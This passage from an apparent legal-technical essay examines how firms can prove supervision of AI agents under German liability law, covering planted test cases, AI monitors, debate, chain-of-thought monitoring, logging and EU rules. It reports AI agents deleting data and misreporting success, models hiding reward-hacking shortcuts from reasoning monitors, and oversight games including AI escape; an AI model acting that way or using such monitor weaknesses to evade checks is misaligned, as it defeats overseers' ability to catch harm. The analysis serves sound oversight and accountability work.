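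German courts usually accept occasional spot checks of a driver with a long good record. This makes sense because a driver's careless habits are likely to show on almost any trip. But an agent that does serious harm once in 5,000 actions may look flawless the rest of the time.

### Evidence that a review worked

An approval record proves that someone approved an action, but not that they read the request or would have refused a bad one. When nearly every request deserves approval, careful and careless reviewers leave much the same record.

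The time spent on each decision is some further evidence, mainly against the firm. Someone who approved 600 requests in an hour spent an average of six seconds on each, far less than people needed to read the history of an action in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A long time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect.

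Refusals are useful evidence if the firm records the reasons for them. One justified refusal of a dangerous deletion shows that the reviewer could stop the action and did. The refusal rate alone is weaker evidence, since a reviewer can raise it by refusing harmless actions. A change in the rate may be informative, for example if refusals almost disappear towards the end of every shift.

The best evidence comes from planted test cases, which are requests with known answers that the firm mixes into the reviewer's ordinary work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) compares them to the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators face when they requalify. The cases should be new to the reviewer, and someone independent should establish the right answers beforehand. The test should also include harmless cases, because a reviewer who refuses every request will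 catch every harmful one.

A standard measure that takes both into account is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the reviewer refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve). A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell harmful cases from harmless ones. From the totals Hossain and colleagues report, *d′* was about 1.3 for people who saw a short description and 1.8 for those who saw the consequence. The additional information therefore seems to have made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as more cautious.

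The booking firm could plant 100 dangerous requests over a few months and, like Anthropic, make sure that nothing happens if someone approves one. If its reviewers refuse 90, the firm can be 95% confident that they catch about 82% to 95% of such requests. These tests resemble the covert inspections that the Bundesgerichtshof expected of the bus company. A firm may need them under § 831 even if the provision does not cover AI agents, because the reviewers are human helpers and the firm may have to prove that it supervised them.

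Planted cases measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of harm the firm thought to plant. A reviewer who always spots a command to delete a database may miss one that moves bookings to the wrong client. In the programming experiment, people fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task.

Firms also have to keep running the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that an annual test is a poor measure of how well people review on an ordinary working day. Firms must also be prepared to act on the results. If a firm's reviewers catch 14 of 100 dangerous requests and it changes nothing, a client who sues can use the results as evidence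 against it.

### Reviewing only high-impact actions

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people to review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second may be less safe, because a tired reviewer who has approved 300 routine requests may also approve the dangerous one that follows. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common solution. Software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them, then blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

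Limiting human review to irreversible actions could make the workload manageable. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents using its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though an AI model made that judgement with limited knowledge of the systems involved.

Suppose 500 of the booking firm's 100,000 weekly actions delete or overwrite client data, and 15 of the 20 harmful actions are among them. Reviewing all 500 for three minutes each would take 25 hours a week. A random sample of 500 actions would include a harmful one in only about one week in ten.

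The reviewers still have to recognise the 15 harmful actions. At the rates in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw only a short description would stop about 7 of them and wrongly refuse about 40 of the 485 harmless actions. Reviewers who saw the consequence would stop about 11 and wrongly refuse about 69. They would probably stop fewer harmful actions than these rates suggest, because only 3% of the requests would be harmful, compared with half in the experiment.

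Concentrating review in this way works only if actions are sorted correctly. A rule that covered only database commands would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent its command to the hosting company. Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps, as in the invoice example. A random sample of the actions classed as routine would reveal gross sorting errors, but it would rarely include a harmful action, because only 5 of the 99,500 are harmful. The firm would learn more by sending known high-impact actions through the system and counting how many reach a person.

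Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to have someone approve the agent's plan, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people may read plans more critically than single commands. But a plan for the PocketOS task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent did that only after its credential failed. Approving a plan is good evidence of supervision only if the software makes the agent ask again when it departs from the plan.

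A deployer that leaves high-impact actions to an automated check may also have to explain why it ignored its provider's advice. Anthropic, for example, made automated checks the default but still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

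## What AI monitors and scalable oversight can prove

The booking firm can't pay 42 people to read everything its agents do, but another AI system can read all 100,000 actions a week. Reading them all proves little, since a program that passes every action as harmless does that too. The firm has to show how many of the 20 harmful actions its system would catch and what happens after it catches one.

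Research on scalable oversight has produced several ways to supervise AI agents. An AI critic can point out possible faults to a person, two models can debate in front of a judge, the deployer can split work into parts small enough to check, or a monitor can flag suspicious actions on its own. Deployers already use critics and monitors, but debate is still mostly a research subject.

### When the supervisor is the weaker model

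Much of this research asks whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, because the most capable model has no superior to check it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with games in which one model tries to defeat another model's supervision. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the opponent's score in a game is *D* points above the supervisor's, the supervisor wins with probability

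1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

This is one half when the two are equal and 1 in 11 when the opponent is 400 points ahead. The researchers then worked out how a model's score in each game rises with its general ability, which they took from a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. From this they estimated how often supervision would succeed if the opponent's general score were 400 points higher:

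| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after reading two models' arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one that then checks the next.

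*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) correctly notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%. But that is almost no better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games, a random player hardly ever wins.

A court shouldn't treat these figures as the success rate of a deployer's monitor. The games are simple, the models are old, and the researchers told the opponents to deceive. The booking firm mostly has to worry about an agent that makes mistakes, and such an agent doesn't hide what it is doing. But the firm's monitor probably also works less well the further its capability falls behind the agent's. A firm that upgrades its agent but keeps last year's monitor has widened that gap, perhaps without noticing. It can usually close the gap by buying a monitor as capable as the agent, though if it uses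 the same model for both, they may make the same mistakes.

### Critics that help a person judge

A critic is a model that reads an agent's work and lists suspected faults. A person then checks each one and decides whether it is real. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which trained critics caught more bugs in code than unaided people did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

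Deployers can buy AI code reviewers of this kind today. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, significantly less than the share they adopted from people. The rejected suggestions weren't necessarily wrong, but a developer who turns down five out of six may soon stop reading them closely.

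Critics also overlook much of what people notice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 expert-confirmed concerns about changes to these files. Given the same changes and the full project, the best of three AI reviewers raised 3.9% of those concerns. In everyday reviews, 24.6% of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments, which were more often about formatting. The comparison measures agreement with people, not whether the AI comments were useful. Still, the booking firm shouldn't expect a critic to notice that its agent's prompt has no rule about backups.

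### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, such as whether a deletion is safe. They reply to each other's arguments over several rounds, and then a judge picks a side. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws that the judge couldn't find alone, by having an opponent point them out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of a little-known scientific or technological development. Participants chose between two statements about the development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy did not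 improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Reviewers of AI agents are usually in that second situation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this point about anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If the booking firm's agent writes its own request to delete a table, the reviewer sees only the argument for deleting it. The firm could easily have a second model argue against each deletion, but it is less clear whether this would help. A score of 57.6% is poor when there are only two answers to choose from, and none of the questions was about an agent's actions. The firm would have to test the arrangement on its own reviewers with planted cases.

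The case for letting an AI system judge the debate is weaker than the case for letting a person do so. In one of the settings Carro and colleagues tested, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most settings showed no gain comparable to the one for human judges.

Debate may be more useful to providers than to deployers, because providers can use it in training. When an AI judge grades a model's answers during training, the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, added a critic that argued against each of the model's answers to a set of mathematics problems. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with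 72.6% without the critic. But in early runs the critic won nearly every time by writing more, until the researchers capped its length. A deployer that relies on an AI judge should check that the judge doesn't favor arguments just because they are longer.

### Splitting work into checkable parts

Moving a client's bookings to a new database involves exporting, converting and importing them, comparing the two copies, and deleting the old one. Ordinary software can do the comparison without AI by counting the bookings and adding up the payments in each copy. Deployers can do this today, and it makes unusually good evidence because the check gives the same answer every time and an expert can repeat it for the court.

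Most of what an agent does is harder to check this way. *Process reward models* score each step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. In *recursive reward modelling*, people train AI evaluators that then help them evaluate harder work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps often have verifiable answers. The paper also says it is too early to rank these methods, or debate, for agents in commercial use.

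Two models can also narrow a disagreement down to a single step, so that the judge has to check only that step. Some protocols come with a mathematical proof that a few human judgements are enough to catch a wrong claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes into account that people can carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees therefore depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, and the user has to supply both numbers. If the verdict on a fifty-step job depends on one step, and the reviewer misjudges such steps one time in five, the verdict will also be wrong one time in five.

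*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared step-by-step resolution with debate, using AI judges of different strengths. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with step-by-step resolution, while the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A method that helps one judge can therefore hurt another, which gives deployers a reason to test the pairing of method and judge they use. Splitting up the work also does not address harm that arises only when the steps are combined, as in the invoice data example.

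### Monitors that decide without a person

A monitor receives an action with some context, such as the agent's task and recent steps, and returns a verdict. Software then blocks the action, sends it to a person or only records the alert. The automated check that replaced most approval requests in Claude Code runs before the action is taken, so it can prevent harm. Deployers can also build a monitor by giving a general-purpose model a description of what their agents must not do.

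Good measurements exist for the related task of reviewing code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave 90 code changes written by AI agents to three Claude models. All 90 had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole project and run tests of their own. Each model worked at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much it does before it answers:

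| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The models also rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. The miss rates may be somewhat too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have checked something the original request didn't require. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product puts code through AI review, so they had no commercial reason to find that such reviewers miss so many wrong changes.

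A deployer that ran its monitor at the lowest setting would have to explain why, and cost may not justify it. The 270 Opus reviews cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each, and the Haiku reviews cost less than half a cent each. At those prices, reviewing all of the booking firm's actions would cost roughly $8,600 a week with Opus and $460 with Haiku, both far less than the cost of 1,667 hours of human work. Checking a single database command should also cost less than checking a code change.

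### What the alerts are worth

Suppose the booking firm's monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This is much better than the code reviewers managed, though a dangerous command is probably easier to recognise than a subtle bug. In a typical week, the monitor catches 16 of the 20 harmful actions and misses 4. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,980 harmless actions, which is about 500. Only 16 of the 516 alerts, or about 3%, are for harmful actions.

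One person could read all 516 alerts, since at three minutes each they would take about 26 hours a week. But 97% of the alerts would be false, and the person might well start dismissing them. The best group in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved 24% of harmful requests. A reviewer who did as well would stop about 12 of the 16 harmful actions that the monitor flagged. The firm's supervision as a whole would then miss 8 of the 20 harmful actions, twice as many as the monitor alone. Blocking every flagged action automatically would stop all 16, but would also delay about 500 harmless actions a week.

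Many monitors return a score, and the deployer chooses how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold might cut the miss rate to 5% but raise the false-alarm rate to 5%. The monitor would then catch 19 harmful actions and raise about 5,000 false alarms, which would take 250 hours to read. No threshold is right for every firm, but each firm should be able to explain its choice. A firm that raised its threshold because staff complained about the number of alerts should have checked how many more harmful actions the monitor would miss.

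The false-alarm rate is easier to prove than the miss rate. Almost everything the agents do is harmless, so the firm can estimate the false-alarm rate from an ordinary week's alerts. Missed actions leave no alert to count, and the firm may learn of them only when a client complains, so it has to plant test cases, as it does for its human reviewers. If the monitor catches 80 out of 100 planted cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for actions like the planted ones is between about 13% and 29%.

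A single score can hide this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, rates monitoring by multiplying the share of bad cases caught by the share of harmless cases passed. The booking firm's monitor would score 0.8 × 0.995, or about 0.80. A monitor that caught all 20 harmful actions but flagged a fifth of the harmless ones would get the same score, but raise about 20,000 false alarms a week. The measure is reasonable for comparing models in research, but a court would need to know the two rates separately and how often harmful actions occur.

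### When a second monitor helps

A firm might add a second monitor with the same 20% miss rate and let either one raise an alert. If their errors are independent, both miss the same harmful action 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which is less than one action a week. If they always miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing and the firm still misses 20%, or 4 a week. For two monitors with the same miss rate *m*, the share that both miss is

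*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, the two monitors together miss 12%, three times what the firm would expect if it simply multiplied the rates. The second monitor also costs something in false alarms. If those are independent, the weekly number rises from about 500 to almost 1,000.

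Two monitors' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because the monitors may use the same model or similar training data. If both receive the same incomplete description of an action, they also lack the same fact. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that errors recurred when a model reread the same material, though the records don't show whether they were the same errors. Carro and colleagues found that panels of three to seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than a single judge. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This is a reason to have monitors report without discussing the case first.

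Using different products doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The three AI reviewers in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* raised 75, 62 and 25 of the 1,912 human concerns, or 162 in all. If they had been independent, about 4 of these would have been duplicates, but 30 were, perhaps because some concerns are easier to spot than others. Together they raised 132 different concerns and missed the other 93%.

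The booking firm can measure the overlap by sending the same 100 planted actions through both monitors. If each misses 20 and both miss the same 4, the firm has some support for its claimed 4% miss rate. If both miss the same 17, the combined miss rate is 17%, because the second monitor catches only 3 of the 20 actions the first one misses. Without such a test, a firm that claims a 4% miss rate in court is only assuming that its monitors' misses are independent.

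### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads it may learn, for example, that an agent is about to delete a volume because it has assumed the volume belongs to the test system. The command alone may look the same whether the assumption is right or wrong. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

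The method depends on the agent continuing to mention what matters in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that this could be fragile. In October 2026 Google published figures on how it can fail. During training, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

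This was a small training run, not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

Suppose that the booking firm's monitor could recognise a harmful action only when the agent's reasoning mentioned it, and that the agent changed in the same way. The monitor would at first miss at least 2 of the 20 harmful actions, and later at least 7. The firm would see fewer alerts each week and might conclude that its agent was improving. A fall in alerts is evidence of better conduct only if the firm has checked that the monitor still catches planted cases.

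A deployer has little control over this, because the provider trains the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" mostly taught models to hide their intent. But avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model trained with a common penalty that keeps it close to its earlier version learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

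Monitoring models through their written reasoning may also become harder as they grow more capable, and OpenAI expects it to. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Both can rise as developers improve their models, although OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect.

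The booking firm should test its monitor on the same planted cases with and without the agent's reasoning. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 25% without it, losing access to the reasoning would do little damage. If the rate rises to 70%, the firm's supervision depends on a property of the model that could disappear in the next version. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released test data and code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A deployer can start with these but would still need cases from its own databases.

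### The monitor as a manager

A firm that leaves supervision to a monitor is much like the estate owner in the 1951 case, who had to prove that he had taken care over his manager. By the same reasoning, the firm should have to prove that it chose, tested and maintained its monitor with care. Otherwise it could answer any claim by pointing out that a monitor was running.

The firm should have to prove its care over both the monitor and the agent, even though the estate owner had to prove care only over the manager. A victim can at least sue a manager, even one with little money, but nobody can sue a monitor. If proof about the monitor were enough, a client could be left with no one to sue.

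To select a monitor carefully, a firm should know its miss rate for the kinds of harm the firm's agents could do, and should have considered whether it is likely to share the agent's mistakes, even if the product is well known. If the agent's provider also supplies the monitor, the firm may have no say in how it works, but can still plant test cases and ask for the provider's own results. If the provider refuses to share any, the firm would have reason to look elsewhere or to keep a person in charge of deletions.

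A monitor needs upkeep because a change to the agent's model, its tools or the format of its actions can make the monitor worse even if nobody touches it. The firm should rerun the planted cases after each such change, and after any change to the monitor's own model or instructions. It also has to detect when the monitor stops working. If the software lets every action through while the monitor is down, the dashboard will show no alerts, just as it would if the agent had done nothing wrong.

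The duty to organise also applies to the people who review the monitor's alerts. A firm whose monitor sends 516 alerts a week to an employee with two free hours has the same problem as the Hamburg landlord. The monitor's low miss rate won't help the firm if the alert about a client's database was number 300 in the queue.

An AI monitor makes it easier to prove whether better supervision would have prevented the harm. A firm that never tested its monitor might argue that a careful firm's monitor would have missed this deletion too. A court could only guess whether a careful human manager would have caught it, but an expert can test the careful firm's monitor on the recorded action, with the context available at the time. The expert can repeat the test a hundred times, because the verdict may vary. If the monitor flags the deletion in 95 runs, the firm's argument fails, but if it flags it in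 only 5, the firm has good evidence that better monitoring would probably not have saved the client's bookings.

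## What the logs must show and who must produce them

An expert can rerun a monitor on the deletion only if the firm recorded the deletion and what came before it. Much of the other proof also depends on records, because nobody at the firm watched the agent's every step. The evidence of what the agent did is mostly in the *log*, the time-stamped record of its instructions, actions, tool calls and results.

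Yao would make the log the main evidence in lawsuits about agents. A court would read it to find where the agent left its authorised task, instead of guessing what the user privately intended or what happened inside the model. Yao's proposed standard of care for developers also includes forensic logging, meaning records good enough for an investigation.

### A sample log

Suppose one of the booking firm's agents is moving a client's bookings to a new database. An outsider who knows nothing about the firm's systems should be able to reconstruct what happened from entries like these:

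| Time | Recorded by | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Agent software | Task: move client 212's bookings, then delete the old table. Prompt version 14 | What had the firm told the agent to do? |
| 14:02:07 | Agent software | Exact model version | Was this the model the firm had tested? |
| 14:02:08 | Old database | Agent logs in with an account that can read and delete | What could the agent do? |
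| 14:09:31 | Old database | Agent reads 482 bookings | What did it do? |
| 14:09:33 | New database | 421 bookings arrive, 61 fail | Did it work? |
| 14:09:40 | Agent software | Agent reports that all bookings have moved and asks to delete the old table | What did the agent ask for, and on what grounds? |
| 14:09:41 | Monitor | Alert: deletion of client data. Request goes to a reviewer | Did the monitoring notice? |
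| 14:11:20 | Review software | Reviewer opens the request. Screen shows the command and the agent's report | What did the reviewer know? |
| 14:11:26 | Review software | Reviewer approves | Who decided, and how quickly? |
| 14:11:27 | Old database | Agent deletes 482 bookings | When did the harm happen, and how large was it? |

The client has lost 61 bookings. The new database had recorded the failures almost two minutes before the reviewer approved the deletion, but the reviewer's screen didn't show them. The log entry about the screen makes the firm's choice of what to show reviewers look like the bigger mistake; without that entry, the reviewer would look far more careless than they were. Deleting the old table was part of the agent's task, but on Yao's approach the agent left that task when it asked to delete the table after an incomplete copy.

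A log of commands without results would not have shown the 61 failures. The entry "prompt version 14" is useless unless the firm kept the text of that version. If several agents share the work, the log needs an entry each time one passes work to another, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026).

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that firms often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

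Inaccurate clocks can also make logs misleading. If the old database's clock ran ten seconds slow, the log would show the deletion at 14:11:17, before the reviewer had opened the request, and the agent would seem to have acted without approval. The firm therefore needs to synchronise its systems' clocks and record how far they drift.

### Making a log hard to alter

A firm facing a large claim has a motive to change its log, and an agent with broad access could damage the log by accident. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted logging set up so that no interested party, which includes the deployer, could manipulate the data.

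One common technique is a *hash chain*. A *hash function* turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a changed text should give a different one. In a chain, software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code:

*hₙ* = H(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

A toy version uses three numbers from the sample log. Each code is the last two digits of the entry plus three times the previous code, starting from zero. The last column shows the result if the firm changes 421 to 482 to make the copy look complete, then recalculates the codes.

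| Entry | Original number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings read | 482 | 82 | 82 |
| Bookings that arrived | 421 | 67 | 28 |
| Bookings deleted | 482 | 83 | 66 |

The final code is now 66, so anyone who has kept the original 83 can tell that somebody altered the log. The toy function is easy to cheat, because 521 would give the same code as 421. A real one such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes and is designed to make such substitutes impractical to find.

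The chain offers little protection if the firm holds the only copy, because the firm could change an entry and recalculate every later code. Someone outside the firm has to hold the latest code. If the firm sent the code to its insurer or a time-stamping service every hour, it could still rewrite up to an hour of entries, or about 600 actions at its usual rate. Sending the code every minute would reduce this to about 10.

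The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. A log kept in the volume that the PocketOS agent deleted would have disappeared along with the backups. A separate account is safer if it accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones, and if the systems the agent uses hold no credential for it. As far as possible, the entries should come from the systems the agent acts on. In the sample log, the new database recorded 61 failures while the agent reported complete success. If the agent had written the whole log, the log would have shown only the false report, and a hash chain would not have exposed the error because it detects only changes made after an entry is written.

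### Events that never reached the log

An intact chain is evidence that nobody has changed the entries since the software added them. It can't show that the entries were true, or that the software recorded everything. A firm that logged only its agents' database commands would have an intact log that omitted any command sent to its hosting company, like the one an agent sent at PocketOS.

Some gaps in the logs are easy to detect. An outage will be obvious if the logging software numbers its entries and writes a new one every minute, even when nothing happens. The monitor should record the actions it passes as well as those it flags, so that its outages are obvious too.

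These measures don't help when the agent acts by a route that the firm doesn't log. The firm can look for such routes by comparing its log with other companies' records. If the hosting company recorded 1,204 commands from the agent's credential and the firm's log contains 1,198, six are missing. The firm can also test each route it knows of with a harmless action and check that the action appears in the log. An action by a route nobody thought of, on a system that keeps no records, would still go unnoticed until somebody saw the damage.

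### Who must keep logs under the AI Act

The AI Act has three provisions on logs, all limited to high-risk systems. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring by providers and deployers.

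Article 12 prescribes specific log entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not specifically mention an agent's permissions or the text of its prompt. A log could therefore comply with the Act without containing enough information for a court to reconstruct a deletion.

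Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers for the logs they control (European Commission). In both cases, other law, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

A deployer that deletes its log after six months may comply with the Act but lose evidence it needs to defend itself in a later lawsuit. Most claims in Germany expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of them, so a client that discovers its loss in January 2027 can normally sue until the end of 2030.

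The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties. It generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It also lets the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, order the companies it supervises to retain data. But the office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a client seeking damages can't rely on that data.

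### What a missing log should mean

If a missing log had no legal consequences, a firm whose log showed carelessness would be better off losing it. To prevent this, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that if the log is missing, or the defendant doesn't give the victim reasonable access to it, the court should presume that the log would have proved the point in dispute. The defendant could still prove the opposite.

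The experts give the example of a collision between two self-driving cars that would normally have exchanged signals to agree which goes first. The injured owner of one car sues the owner of the other, who refuses to disclose her car's log. The court would presume that her car signaled the other to go first and then went first itself. The court would presume the same if her car had never recorded such data, but she could then recover her loss from the producer for failing to build in logging.

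This presumption is narrower than the one in § 831. If the booking firm had lost only the approval entries, the court would presume that nobody approved the deletion, and the rest of the log would still count as evidence. The firm already has to prove its supervision under § 831, so the proposal would add little there. It would matter more under § 823, where the victim normally has to prove carelessness.

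The presumption could be harsh on a firm that loses its log through no fault of its own, because the firm would have to rebut it without the log. But the client is even less to blame, and a firm can keep a second copy cheaply. The experts didn't want logging everywhere, and rejected it for a talking doll that might slip brand names into its conversations with a child, because the log would have to include recordings of the child and the harm to privacy would outweigh any benefit.

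This remains a proposal. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have enacted something similar for high-risk systems.

### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU has new disclosure rules for claims about defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain liable for defective products even if they took care. According to IMDA's paper, these products include AI systems. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the directive covers damage to natural persons (human beings, not companies) from products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

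Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it fails to, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal role is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

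The directive won't help the booking firm's clients, because they are companies. It could help a pedestrian injured by an AI-controlled vehicle, but the claim would be against the manufacturer or another supplier. A business that only uses an agent is not a defendant under the directive.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
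| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and certain other suppliers | Disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
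| Expert group's proposal | Producers and operators | Producers build in logging; operators give victims access or face a presumption | Not law |

None of the binding rules would normally require the booking firm to keep a log. The firm's reason to keep one is that, without a log, it will probably lose wherever it has the burden of proof.

### Objections to logging by design

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2020) objects that a defendant could escape the expert group's presumption simply by handing over its data. The victim would then have to find and interpret the relevant part of an enormous record.

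Bertolini illustrates this with a man who has a robotic hand and is injured in a car crash. The hand translates signals from his nerves into movements and logs them. To blame its manufacturer, he would have to find the signals that the hand might have misread and show that a correct reading would have avoided both the wrong movement and the crash. He would also have to prove that the misreading came from a defect that already existed when surgeons implanted the hand. Even then, the manufacturer's engineers could interpret the same data differently.

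An expert who can do this work may cost more than a small claim is worth. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) therefore expect many victims of minor damage to give up and bear costs that the businesses profiting from the technology ought to pay. Bertolini and Episcopo would rather change the rules on liability than the rules on evidence. For example, the law could free victims from proving that a defect existed and caused the damage, and let the producer or operator contest both points.

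The objection is strong where the victim has the burden of proof, but much weaker under § 831, because there the firm has to find the right entries and explain them. A firm that hands over six months of records, about 2.6 million actions, and leaves the court to work out what they mean has not proved adequate supervision.

The expert group also wanted victims to receive the data in a readable format, and wanted whoever compensates the victim first, such as an insurer, to have access to it. An insurer that handles thousands of small claims can afford an expert when a single victim can't. The Product Liability Directive lets courts order the disclosing party to present evidence in an easily understandable form, if the effort required is proportionate.

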